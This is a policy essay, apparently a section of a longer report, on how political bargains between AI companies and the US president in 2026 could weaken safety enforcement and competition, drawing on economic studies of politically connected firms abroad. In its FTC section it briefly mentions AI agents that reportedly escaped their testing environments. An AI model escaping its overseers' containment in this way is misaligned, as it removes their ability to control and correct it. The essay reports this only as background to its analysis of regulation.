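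The study shows that officials can use tariff exemptions to punish opponents as well as reward supporters, although a wrongly granted exemption doesn't put lives at risk as a bad safety decision can. An AI company that sees a competitor suffer for its politics may conclude that it needs a good relationship with the president just to get ordinary treatment.

### Do risky firms seek connections?

Connected firms could have worse safety records because the connection lets them take risks, or because firms that already take risks seek protection. Fisman and Wang's model implies some of the second effect, because a firm that would save more by neglecting safety has more to gain from hiring a former official. In their data, connected executives were most common in construction and coal mining.

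Fisman and Wang try to separate the two by following the same firm over time, but a firm could still hire a former mayor just before starting a dangerous project. They reply that investors would then have half expected an accident, so the shares of connected firms should have fallen less than others after one, but they fell more. Sales and employment also did not grow faster at connected firms, as they might have if the firms had hired the mayor to support an expansion. These arguments make selection less likely to explain the whole gap, but they don't exclude it.

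American firms in trouble seem to turn to politics. *Lobbying Against Enforcement* reports that about half of the Securities and Exchange Commission's investigations involve companies that lobby, and about a quarter involve companies that make campaign contributions, both more than double the rates among companies in general. This does not contradict Correia's finding, because Correia compared companies that had all corrected their accounts. But if companies become politically active only after regulators take an interest, a simple count could make that activity look harmful to them.

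The close elections provide the clearest evidence, because neither a firm's pollution nor its lawyers can decide a nearly tied race. They show that a connection itself reduces penalties. They cannot show whether firms that pollute more also donate more, and they measure only the effect of having a few more allies in Congress. The reform Jia and Nie studied was also outside the mines' control, but other things may have changed in China during the same three years.

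Under either explanation, a company's closeness to the White House is not evidence that its models are safe. To remove the harm, though, a government needs to know which explanation is right. If connections cause risk, independent inspectors could make connected firms safer, but if risky firms seek connections, the companies most eager for a deal may be the ones that most need inspecting.

### Where an AI company could escape

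The studies found favouritism at different stages, and most of them did not examine the rules themselves.

| Study | Inspections | Penalties | Rules | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisman and Wang | Fewer reported violations before accidents, but possibly by chance | Fewer pollution fines in some comparisons | Not studied | Two to three times as many worker deaths |
| Jia and Nie | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | Not studied | More deaths under provincial control |
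| Correia | Not measured separately | Fewer enforcement actions, lower penalties | Not studied | Not studied |
| Heitz and colleagues | No difference | Fewer and smaller | Not studied | No difference in emissions |
| Fotak and colleagues | Not applicable | Not applicable | More exemptions for Republican donors, fewer for Democratic donors | Not studied |

Weak rules are probably the most important of the three for American AI companies. Few federal safety requirements apply to these companies, so a friendly official would have few inspections or penalties to call off.

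Comparisons between connected and unconnected firms cannot detect this kind of leniency, because a weak rule benefits every firm in the industry. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, but they face no stricter federal rule than the companies that did. Even if a future study found that the government treated signatories and other developers identically, that would not show that it had protected the public.

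The Chinese results on accidents also apply poorly to AI companies. Officials in China did act after workers died, and the threat of this presumably kept some firms careful. A fatal mining accident can be terrible but limited, and the government can then make the company comply. But some accidents that AI companies have promised to prevent, such as a model helping someone cause an epidemic, could be so large that enforcement afterwards would come much too late.

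### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Some general federal laws apply to AI companies, and one agency is using them. On 30 September 2026, the day after the accord, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. The inquiry had reportedly been under way for months (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). On 15 October, Washenko reported that the commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, 2026).

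The commission has revealed little about what it suspects. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarizes reports by CBS and ABC, notes that the inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive practices and that neither broadcaster described specific conduct. Stan links the inquiry to the AI agents that escaped from their testing environments. If that link is correct, the commission might ask whether the companies misled customers about how well they controlled their models, or exposed outsiders to harm they could not avoid.

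It is less clear whether the FTC is investigating METR or only wants information from it. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) names METR alongside the two companies, but Bot Mutiny's summary of the CBS report mentions it only as an organization that the FTC planned to ask for information. If the FTC treats METR as a suspect rather than a witness, other evaluators may become more reluctant to write down what they find, and companies more reluctant to give them access.

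Andrew Ferguson, the commission's chairman, leads the inquiry. He was present when the companies signed the accord, and five days later Trump made him one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which deals with the same companies. Congress designed the FTC to work somewhat independently of the president, but in his other role Ferguson answers to Trump.

### Enforcement or leverage?

The inquiry may show that a bargain with the president does not protect a company from the law. It began before the accord and continued after the signing. Ferguson's new job did not stop it either, since the subpoenas came eleven days after he joined the Force. A subpoena is also a serious step, because the commission can ask a court to enforce it, and it gives the government access to documents that the accord does not provide.

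The investigation may also have become a source of leverage within the bargain. A company that needs Ferguson's goodwill in one role has a reason to please him in the other. It might make an unrelated concession in the hope that the investigation will end quietly. Ferguson would not have to threaten anyone, because the company's lawyers can see the connection. No public evidence shows that this has happened.

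Leverage could even help safety. If Ferguson used the inquiry to press the companies to carry out their audits properly, punishment for breaking the accord would become more likely, but only while he kept pressing them.

The FTC subpoenas are weaker evidence than they seem that favoured firms face normal safety enforcement. At the EPA, connected firms were investigated as often as other firms, and their advantage appeared only when the agency decided on penalties. In China, connected firms lost their protection after highly visible accidents, and the FTC inquiry also follows publicly known failures. Both patterns suggest that favouritism was least likely to show when this case opened, so its outcome will be more informative.

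One sign of favouritism would be the commission treating similar companies differently. Meta has also disclosed an incident involving its AI, and its chief executive reportedly drafted the accord. The commission has not named every company under investigation, so Meta may be among them. If Meta never had to answer the same questions, the commission should be able to explain why, perhaps because Meta's incident was less serious. The commission is pursuing OpenAI as well as Anthropic, which weakens any suspicion that it is retaliating against Anthropic for fighting the administration in court.

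Timing would be another clue. If the commission narrowed its demands soon after a company made an unrelated concession, without new evidence about the company's conduct, leverage would be the more natural explanation. One such case would prove little, because companies and the government now announce agreements so often that some will fall close to a step in the investigation by chance.

How the FTC ends the case matters most. It usually settles such cases with a public order that describes the alleged violation and what the company must do. A company that breaks the order can face civil penalties. An order requiring specific safeguards would be good evidence of real enforcement, particularly if the commission imposed similar terms on every company with a similar failure. If the commission instead closed the case without giving reasons, it might have found no violation, or the company might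 have offered something more valuable than compliance. Outsiders could tell which only if the commission published its findings, or if Congress or an inspector general obtained the staff's recommendations and compared them with Ferguson's decision.

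## Do such bargains keep competitors out?

Bargains with a single powerful leader have often protected firms from competitors as well as from inspectors. China is the main counterexample, because many local governments there sponsored rival firms and helped new ones enter even officially closed industries. The American AI bargains of 2026 have not visibly shut out any competitors so far, but they share some features with bargains that did.

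A deal can become a barrier to competitors in several ways. Officials can grant a required licence to a favoured firm and refuse it to a rival. They can exempt one firm from a costly rule that its competitors must still follow, or give it something scarce, such as land or cheap energy. They can also let the firms in the deal write an industry standard, which those firms will probably base on what they already do, leaving newcomers to adapt to it.

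### The president's family in Tunisia

Zine El Abidine Ben Ali ruled Tunisia from 1987 until the 2011 revolution. The new government confiscated his family's assets, which gave economists an unusually reliable list of politically connected firms. In *All in the Family* (2014), Rijkers, Freund and Nucifora matched 662 of these firms with census and tax records. In 2010 the family's firms provided 1.7 per cent of private-sector wage jobs but made 15.8 per cent of net profits.

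The World Bank's *All in the Family, State Capture in Tunisia* (2014) gave the better-known figure of 21 per cent, based on an earlier list of 220 firms. Even the lower figure overstates the family's dominance, because many other firms reported losses, which reduced the total. Among firms that made a profit, the family's share was 10.8 per cent.

The family did best in industries that the government had partly closed. In some, such as telecommunications and air transport, every company needed the government's authorization to operate, and foreigners also needed permission to own more than half of a new company. A commission chaired by the prime minister decided on the foreigners' requests. From 2005 it handled only two or three a year and approved about half.

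| Ben Ali family's share in 2010 | Industries with both restrictions | Other industries under the investment law |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Jobs | 10.5% | 1.0% |
| Output | 42.6% | 1.2% |
| Net profits | 54.5% | 3.3% |

Part of this gap arose because the family chose profitable industries. When Rijkers and colleagues compared firms within the same industry, the family's profit advantage shrank, although its largest firms still had far bigger market shares than their rivals. In the restricted industries, competition also weakened as the family expanded. When the family's market share rose by 10 percentage points, the rate at which firms closed rose by 0.6 points and the market became more concentrated. In the other industries, the family's expansion made no clear difference.

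The economists did not find a significant fall in the number of new firms, so they have stronger evidence that rivals left the market than that rivals were kept from entering it. In one example of how officials could force a rival out, the education minister closed a respected private school for breaking registration rules. People saw the school as a direct competitor of one founded by Ben Ali's wife.

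The first version of the study, by Nucifora, Rijkers and Freund (2014), also found that new restrictions tended to appear in industries where the family owned or was starting firms, which would suggest that the family shaped the rules. The revised version is more cautious and stresses that causality is hard to establish.

Where an industry had only one of the two restrictions, such as a licence requirement, the family's firms did not consistently outperform others, perhaps because some licences serve a real purpose, such as protecting fish stocks. Requiring a licence for powerful AI models would therefore not be suspicious in itself, but it would matter more whether officials could refuse one without giving a reason that outsiders could test.

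### Egypt and Italy

A government can formally open its economy and still favour its political allies, as Egypt's did under President Hosni Mubarak. From the late 1990s, as his son Gamal gained influence, the government sold state companies and cut tariffs. But businesses often needed official permission to benefit, such as a licence for a new cement or steel factory, or state land for a tourist resort. *Pyramid Capitalism* (Diwan, Keefer and Schiffbauer, 2016) identified 385 politically connected firms, which by 2006 operated in about half of all narrowly defined industries.

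Employment grew more slowly between 1996 and 2006 in the industries that connected firms entered than in those they did not. In other developing countries, the same industries grew at least as fast as the rest, so they were not obviously in decline. Diwan and colleagues attribute the slower growth to the connected firms' privileges, including subsidized energy and protection from imports. If a subsidy lets one firm make steel for 60 when its rivals need 100, a rival that cuts its costs by a fifth still cannot undercut it, so neither firm has much reason to invest in improvements. The industries with connected firms also had more small, unproductive competitors, which fits this explanation.

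The 2016 paper describes the effect as causal. *Pyramid capitalism* (2018), the published version, calls the evidence for this "ample, though not definitive" in its abstract. That seems right, because the study compares industries, and connected businessmen chose which ones to enter.

Italy is a closer match for the United States because it is a rich democracy where power changes hands. *Connecting to Power* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2018) used records of Italian firms and workers from 1993 to 2014, and counted a firm as connected if it employed a local politician. Local politicians in Italy issue many permits and can legally hold ordinary jobs. On average, only 4.5 per cent of firms in an industry were connected, but they accounted for a third of employment.

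Akcigit and colleagues found that market leaders relied more on politicians and less on innovation than their direct competitors did, a pattern they call a leadership paradox. They argue that a connection is useful at first because it helps a firm cope with bureaucracy, but a newcomer then has to beat the leader's product and also get through the bureaucracy that the leader avoids. Leaders can foresee this and may hire politicians partly to discourage challengers. Industries with more connected firms did have fewer new entrants, and those that entered were more likely to be connected themselves.

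To test for cause and effect, the economists compared firms whose politicians belonged to parties that had narrowly won or lost a local election. Firms on the winning side grew much more but did not become more productive, which is good evidence that political connections help a firm grow. This test does not show that connections keep competitors out, because the finding about new entrants comes from simpler comparisons between industries.

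The leading AI companies do not fit the Italian pattern today, since they innovate very quickly. But the Italian results suggest that if progress slows, a company that can no longer stay ahead with better models will have more to gain from political connections.

### Rival mayors in China

Favouritism had a different effect in China. Bai, Hsieh and Song (2019), in *Special Deals with Chinese Characteristics*, argue that the country grew quickly despite poor formal rules because private firms could easily get local officials to help them around those rules. In a southern city they visited in 2013, seven vice-mayors each looked after about 30 firms and spent most of their time attracting businesses and solving their problems. Even the vice-mayor responsible for schools described this as his main job.

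The central government had officially closed 14 industries to private firms, foreign firms or both. Yet by 2007, private firms founded since 1998 made up 62 per cent of all firms in these industries, compared with 67 per cent in unrestricted ones. The 62 per cent figure may overstate how open these industries were. In steel, the rules kept out only large private firms, and the entrepreneur Dai Guofang evaded them by splitting his company into 22 small ones.

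Aluminium is a more convincing example because the newcomers took half the market. In the early 2000s, state-owned Chinalco had a 98 per cent market share and the exclusive right to buy Chinese bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium. East Hope, a private company that mainly sold animal feed, made a deal with the city of Sanmenxia, which had large bauxite deposits. Chinalco fought the deal, but the city had enough political influence to defend it. Other firms made similar deals elsewhere in the province, and by 2008 Chinalco's share had fallen below 50 per cent.

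In China's car industry, Shanghai's government protected its joint venture with General Motors, while the small city of Wuhu backed a local carmaker, Chery. Wuhu's vice-mayor spent years lobbying for Chery's licences. Chery then released a copy of a small General Motors car six months before General Motors was ready to sell the original in China. Wuhu's support got Chery into the industry, but Chery struggled to sell cars in Shanghai and other cities with their own carmakers.

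Bai and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why several official sponsors are better than one. In the model, officials receive a share of a favoured firm's profits. In return, they exempt the firm from bad rules, which raises output, and block its competitors, which can keep better products from consumers. When one official controls the whole market, a larger share of the profits eventually leads him to protect too many weak firms, and real wages fall. With two cities, each official can block competitors only in his own. Protection raises prices there, workers move to the other city, and the damage is smaller but does not disappear.

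The number of sponsors, and how far each one's power reaches, seems the best explanation for the difference between China and Tunisia. A Tunisian firm that the government refused had no other sponsor to turn to. In China, Dai went to prison after the central government shut his steelworks, but he later built the country's largest nickel-iron producer with the support of a different local government. Chinese officials were also unusually capable, which matters because, in the model, rival sponsors do little good if officials can block competitors but cannot help anyone produce more.

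But a market can be open to competitors and still be unsafe. Fisman and Wang's finding of far more worker deaths at connected firms also comes from China. A mayor who helps a company avoid a pointless licensing rule can also help it avoid a fire code, and he has a reason to when cities compete for factories. Governments competing for AI companies could undercut one another on safety in the same way.

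### Who can join an AI bargain?

America resembles China in that its states compete for data centres, so a company that one governor turns away can try another. But only the federal government can award federal contracts, license exports or run the NSA's classified tests. The Super Intelligence Force could strengthen this monopoly because it brings several federal departments together under the president. Before, a company at odds with one department might have found a sponsor in another.

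The first companies to make commitments to the Biden White House, in July 2023, were mostly large. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, warned in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* that established firms could shape such agreements to their advantage while "the newcomers don't have a say". The White House said it would welcome other signatories, and smaller developers such as Cohere and Stability AI joined that September, after the main promises had been written.

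A narrower group signed the 2026 accord, and companies not invited to the White House lunch had little chance to influence it. Being left out need not hurt them, because the accord does not stop them from selling models. Microsoft and Amazon stayed in business without signing.

The accord would become a barrier to competitors if the government bought only from companies with its four layers of control, or if Congress wrote the layers into law without adjusting them for company size. Much of the cost is the same for large and small companies. If a monitoring team, an external auditor and a board committee together cost $5 million a year, for example, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.01 per cent of it on them, while one with $50 million would spend 10 per cent. A start-up may also have no independent directors to put on a committee.

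Some of that burden may be justified. A company that cannot afford to test a model capable of breaking into computer networks probably should not release it. The burden is harder to justify for small companies that build ordinary products on somebody else's model, so a sensible law would base its duties on what a model can do. The accord already leaves out most small companies because its commitments concern frontier models.

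The June executive order could create a barrier for businesses that use AI rather than develop it. A security company chosen as a "trusted partner" could use a new model to find and fix flaws for its customers weeks before its competitors had access to it.

Developers of open-weight models are in a harder position because they publish their models' weights, which lets anyone run and alter the models. WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* explains that users can remove the restrictions on such models much more easily, and that the makers generally cannot see what people use them for. The accord requires companies to monitor their models during deployment, which an open-weight developer cannot do once other people have copied the model. Meta and Nvidia have both released open-weight models and signed anyway, so they presumably read the requirement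 loosely, though a regulator might read it more strictly.

If strict monitoring rules drove out open-weight developers, the closed companies would lose some of their cheapest competitors. The safety concern can still be legitimate. The lawsuit that WHYY describes accuses Stability AI, an open-weight developer, of choosing not to limit its recent models' ability to generate sexual images of children. But the closed companies should not be the only ones to decide how developers can show that an open model is safe enough.

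### Are fewer companies safer?

Keeping competitors out might be good for safety if competition makes AI companies careless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. If there were fewer companies, each might feel less pressure to rush, and they might agree more easily on a slower pace.

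Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds an economic model of this race. Each lab gains by arriving first at AI that surpasses human experts, but a catastrophe would destroy the prize for everyone. Gan measures the danger by cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly risk of catastrophe over the whole race. A cumulative hazard of 1.39, for example, means a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by enough. With N labs, the amount each one demands is

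N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

where r is the rate at which labs discount the future each month, π is the share of the reward that goes to the winner, and κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's chance of winning. Gan sets these at 0.0025, 0.5 and about 0.075. Three labs then each demand a reduction of about 0.083 in cumulative hazard for a month's delay. Put other numbers of labs into the formula, and two each demand about 0.043, five each demand about 0.163, and a single lab with nobody to race demands only 0.0025.

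In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits how much computing power each may use to make models more capable, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 6 per cent. These figures are illustrative, because the 75 per cent is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan assumes 25 per cent instead, racing is still more dangerous than the common rule, but by much less. The result about the number of labs also depends on the assumption that extra labs do not add to the industry's total risk at a given pace. If each lab adds its own risk, more competitors can lead each lab to slow down, although total risk still rises in Gan's calculations.

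A small number of companies does not guarantee restraint either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the risk of disaster is low, both race. If it is high enough, they can hold back without government intervention, because each would lose its future profits in a disaster. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Cooperation becomes harder if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, since it can build a lead before its rival responds. Two secretive companies might therefore race harder than two that let outsiders see their unreleased models.

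Neither model accounts for how concentration makes rules harder to enforce. Cutting off a company that the armed forces rely on is especially hard when there are only two suppliers, because the government would then depend entirely on the other. With ten comparable suppliers, it could punish one to deter the others. Companies that face little competition also have more money and influence to resist rules. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) argues that the winner-take-all market in advanced AI already gives leading companies reasons to under-report risks so that they can release models sooner. This is only partly an argument against concentration, since companies that hurry to release models are still competing.

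So fewer companies could mean less racing but weaker discipline, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. A government doesn't have to choose between less racing and stronger discipline. In Gan's model, most of the benefit comes from a common rule, which could bind any number of companies. If just one of the three labs adopts the slower pace voluntarily, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 57 per cent. Restricting entry is a poor substitute for such a rule, because the remaining companies can still race. More companies would be harder to inspect, but that is a reason to hire more inspectors before restricting entry.

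Open publication might also slow the race. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real open releases come late, leave out some research and help foreign rivals. Publishing a finished model's weights also discloses much less than publishing every discovery, so this result gives open-weight developers only modest support.

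### The lawsuit over slowing down

American antitrust law limits agreements between competitors, even for a good cause. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to coordinate a slowdown, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The four want to represent all paying US subscribers.

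The subscribers object to rivals privately restraining one another. They do not object if a company slows down on its own or if the companies ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The case therefore depends largely on whether there was an agreement. Four executives can publicly support the same idea without promising each other anything, and companies may lawfully reach the same decision independently. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged the pressure not to slow down alone, but that statement asked for government support.

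Even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers cautious. The accord, signed eleven days after the filing, covers audits but not the pace of development. Nothing reported about its drafting links that omission to the lawsuit, but a pledge to slow down would have given the subscribers much better evidence of an agreement. The signatories' regular meetings on safety standards carry less legal risk. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that qualifying joint work on standards is judged under the "rule of reason," which weighs its benefits against the harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically.

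Amodei had foreseen the problem, and in the essay he asked the government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them through a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) had already argued for specific mechanisms that would let labs cooperate without undermining competition policy. It also quoted Anthropic's call for regulators to issue guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation current antitrust law permits. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government intervention to slow AI warn that it could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The same objection applies to a waiver.

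Guidance seems the better first step, because much useful cooperation has little to do with speed or prices. Companies can warn each other about a dangerous flaw, or compare ways of testing for one, without deciding together when to release their products. A joint slowdown is harder to defend under current law, because customers would wait longer for better models. A slowdown might still be worthwhile, but Congress or a regulator could set the pace for everyone without the companies having to agree on it.

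A waiver from the president's officials would also give only limited protection, because the Justice Department can promise not to sue but cannot stop subscribers from suing, as these four did. Only Congress can reliably remove that risk, and it would have to be careful about whom it protected. In Egypt, a steel magnate who was also a senior figure in the ruling party arranged changes to the competition law that effectively exempted his own company, and in 2009 the competition authority dismissed a case against the company.

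## What happens when the leader changes, or changes course?

A personalized bargain can break down when the leader leaves office, when he stays but changes his mind, or when the company loses the executive who made it. Economists have mostly studied leaders who leave. They have found that closely connected firms can lose much of their value when a leader loses power, but they have not measured what happens to the promises those firms made in return. The best evidence on such promises comes from American AI policy after January 2025, when a new president revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI.

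### Rumours about Suharto's health

Suharto ruled Indonesia for three decades, and his children and friends owned some of its largest businesses. Ideally, we would measure how much those businesses owed to him by comparing their value just before and just after he unexpectedly lost power. He never lost power unexpectedly, but between 1995 and 1997, when he was in his seventies, rumours about his health unsettled the Jakarta stock market six times. In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, Fisman used these rumours for an event study, which infers what something is worth to firms from how their share prices move on news about it.

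Fisman measured political connections using ratings from the Castle Group, a consulting firm in Jakarta. It had scored Indonesia's 25 largest business groups from 1 to 5 by how much their profits depended on politics. The companies of Suharto's children and of old allies such as Bob Hasan scored 5, while the Bakrie brothers' companies scored 1. The ratings covered 79 listed firms.

During all six rumours, shares of firms with higher scores did worse. The gap was widest in July 1996, when each extra point on the scale was associated with a return about 0.95 percentage points lower. In the mildest episode, the figure was 0.24.

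Investors presumably took some rumours more seriously than others. Fisman gauged how seriously they took each one by the fall in the whole Jakarta market, after removing the part that other Asian markets could explain. The gap between firms widened almost exactly in step with this measure. For every 1 per cent fall by this measure, a firm lost about 0.28 per cent more than a firm one point below it on the scale.

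A rumour only made Suharto's exit more likely, so the last step was to estimate how much firms would have lost if his exit had been certain. In August 1997, Fisman asked investment bankers in Jakarta how far the market would have fallen if Suharto had suddenly died, and the most common answer was 20 per cent. Multiplying 20 by 0.28 gives an extra loss of 5.6 percentage points for each step on the scale, and a small constant in the equation raises this to 5.8. The best-connected firms were four steps above the least connected, so they would have lost about 23 percentage points more.

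This figure is the estimated gap between the two ends of the scale, though economists often quote it as the share of firms' value that rested on connections. It depends on the bankers' guess, and Fisman warns that the calculation goes "quite far out of sample" because it uses rumours to predict the effect of a death. The pattern behind it is more secure. When Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997, for example, connected firms did no worse than others, so they were not simply more sensitive to bad news.

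Little can be learned from share prices when Suharto resigned in May 1998, because the currency had collapsed, few shares were being traded, and investors had been expecting his resignation for months. His successor, B. J. Habibie, was an old associate of his, so the firms' connections may have lasted beyond his presidency.

Most politicians matter much less to companies than Suharto did. Faccio and Parsley (2007) examined sudden deaths of politicians around the world since 1973 and found that companies based in the politician's home town lost 1.7 per cent relative to the market. Many of those companies probably had no real tie to the politician, which would reduce the average loss. Fisman also cites a study of the American senator Henry Jackson, whose unexpected death lowered the share prices of companies tied to him and raised those of companies tied to his successor on the Armed Services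 Committee, though only slightly. An American president controls far more than a senator and far less than Suharto did, so the effect on an AI company probably lies between these results.

### Protests in Egypt

Hosni Mubarak's fall in February 2011 let economists study a leader's actual exit. In *The Power of the Street*, Acemoglu, Hassan and Tahoun (2017) followed 177 firms on the Egyptian stock exchange. They counted 22 as connected to Mubarak's party because a board member or large shareholder appeared on a list of 6,000 prominent party members that activists had posted online. Another 33 had military holding companies among their main shareholders.

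The exchange closed for weeks during the protests, leaving only nine trading days between the first large demonstration, on 25 January, and 30 March. The market fell by about 20 per cent over those days, and firms connected to the party did 13 percentage points worse than comparable unconnected firms. Acemoglu and colleagues found no such gap in seven earlier periods of similar length. Some investors may have feared that the next government would punish these firms as well as end their privileges, but the economists doubt that this explains much of the gap.

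The period after Mubarak fell is more relevant to a leader who is still in office. The military took over, and in the summer of 2011 it cracked down on protesters. Firms connected to it gained about 8 per cent relative to unconnected firms, a result of borderline statistical significance. They lost 2.4 per cent in November, when protesters retook Tahrir Square, although the military still governed. Across the whole period, a crowd of 500,000 in the square was associated with a relative loss of about 0.8 per cent for firms connected to whichever group was in power.

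Firms connected to rival groups did not gain from these protests, so Acemoglu and colleagues think the protests limited favouritism in general rather than just shifting it to another group's friends. Egypt had weak institutions and unusually large crowds, so the size of the effect will not carry over to the United States. But the finding suggests that a bargain can lose value well before its sponsor leaves, because he has become weaker.

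### Ukraine after the Orange Revolution

Factory output is a more direct measure of what firms do than share prices, which reflect investors' expectations. In late 2004, mass protests over a fraudulent election in Ukraine led to a new vote, which Viktor Yushchenko won. The old regime had favoured businesses in the east of the country, while Yushchenko's support was in the west. He replaced every regional governor, as all Ukrainian presidents do (Earle and Gehlbach, *How Political Turnover Affects Economic Performance*, 2015). This matters to businesses because governors allocate land and permits.

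In *The Productivity Consequences of Political Turnover*, Earle and Gehlbach (2014) used records of 7,684 manufacturers to study what happened after Yushchenko came to power in Ukraine. Over the next three years, productivity in the region that had voted most heavily for him rose by about 17 percentage points relative to the region that had voted most heavily against him. They compared firms within the same industry and allowed for each firm's earlier trend. Large firms, government suppliers and private companies accounted for most of the change. These firms had the most to gain or lose from a change of national government, so Earle and Gehlbach attribute the result mainly to favours for particular firms.

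This comparison cannot show whether western firms improved or eastern firms declined. A rougher one suggests that western firms had been less productive before 2004 and then largely caught up, perhaps because they began to receive support that the old regime had reserved for the east. A change of leader can therefore correct favouritism as well as redirect it. The uncertainty may also have done damage. The new government threatened to take back many privatized companies and seized only two, but some economists blamed the threat for a collapse in growth.

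### What remained of Biden's order

Unlike these firms, the American AI companies had made safety promises that a new leader could drop, and they were also about to face a federal reporting duty. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. It sent selected AI companies a one-off survey in January 2024, and in September its Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed a permanent rule.

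According to Bullock's *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024), the rule would have required any company planning a large enough training run in the next six months to notify the bureau. The bureau would then have sent the company questions, including some about the results of safety tests and the protection of model weights. The company would have had 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. It would have had to report every quarter. Companies that had answered the January survey would only have had to report changes, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024).

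The 2023 White House commitments let companies choose what to share and when. Under the proposed rule, the government would have chosen the questions, and a company that refused to answer could have faced civil or criminal penalties. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected to the rule in principle, although Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of four times. In October 2024, Bullock expected the reporting requirements to remain unless the next administration scrapped them.

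Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, after it had lasted less than fifteen months. The Bureau of Industry and Security had not yet finalized the reporting rule, and appears never to have done so. The government still had the answers to its survey, but they soon went out of date.

The companies' voluntary commitments were separate from the order, so the revocation did not cancel them. In March 2025, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported, citing the watchdog The Midas Project, that Anthropic had deleted its 2023 commitments from its website. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company still intended to honour them. The deletion didn't break the commitments, but it made them harder for outsiders to cite. Nobody has systematically checked whether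 the companies kept these commitments after Biden left, and Wang and colleagues' published scores use evidence only up to the end of 2024.

Technical cooperation lasted better. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026, still lists the center among the outside organizations that have tested its models. The page is the company's own account and doesn't include how much access the testers get. The arrangement probably survived because the government's specialists and the company's engineers both found it useful, whoever was president.

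The same page distinguishes Anthropic's voluntary safety policy from a separate framework, published in December 2025, for complying with California's AI law and other regulations. In February 2026, Anthropic was able to drop its promise to pause training because that promise was in the voluntary policy, but it cannot release itself from the California law in the same way.

### When a leader changes his mind

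Trump also reversed himself while in office. Sixteen months after he ended the effort to make companies report on their models, he signed the June order, which invited developers to let the government see new models early.

This change of course probably improved safety, but for those sixteen months the government received no regular reports from developers, and the officials who would have read them could not gain experience. Even if a leader restores a safeguard quickly, the government cannot recover what it would have learned in the meantime.

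Anthropic faced a harsher reversal when the government designated it a supply-chain risk after the Pentagon had given it an award. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, legal analysts at Lawfare consider this a questionable use of a designation meant for foreign adversaries. The two cases show that this administration's policy can move in either direction, though they are too few to show how often it changes course. Such a reversal is harder for a company to plan for than an election because it has no scheduled date.

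### Jensen Huang's eleven days

A company can also lose the leader who maintained its relationship with a politician. Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, was close to Trump and had reportedly helped to gather support for the September accord. He resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026. *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. Huang soon offered to return. The board turned him down on 17 November, then reinstated him on 23 November.

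*Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that the board's chairman, Harvey Jones, called Huang "the right person to lead NVIDIA" and said his return was in the best interests of stockholders, employees, partners and customers. The vote was unanimous and followed talks with Huang and input from senior government officials (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Trump had publicly called for Huang's return the day before. He told CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do" and he had basically been "represented at the board".

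Trump likes to take credit, so his account is not proof. The board had other reasons to change its mind. Many current and former employees and investors had signed a petition for Huang's return, and NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reported that the share price soared on the news. But the government, unlike shareholders, could offer an assurance that Huang's return posed no national security risk. The allegations had raised that concern, so the government's role was probably important and may have been decisive.

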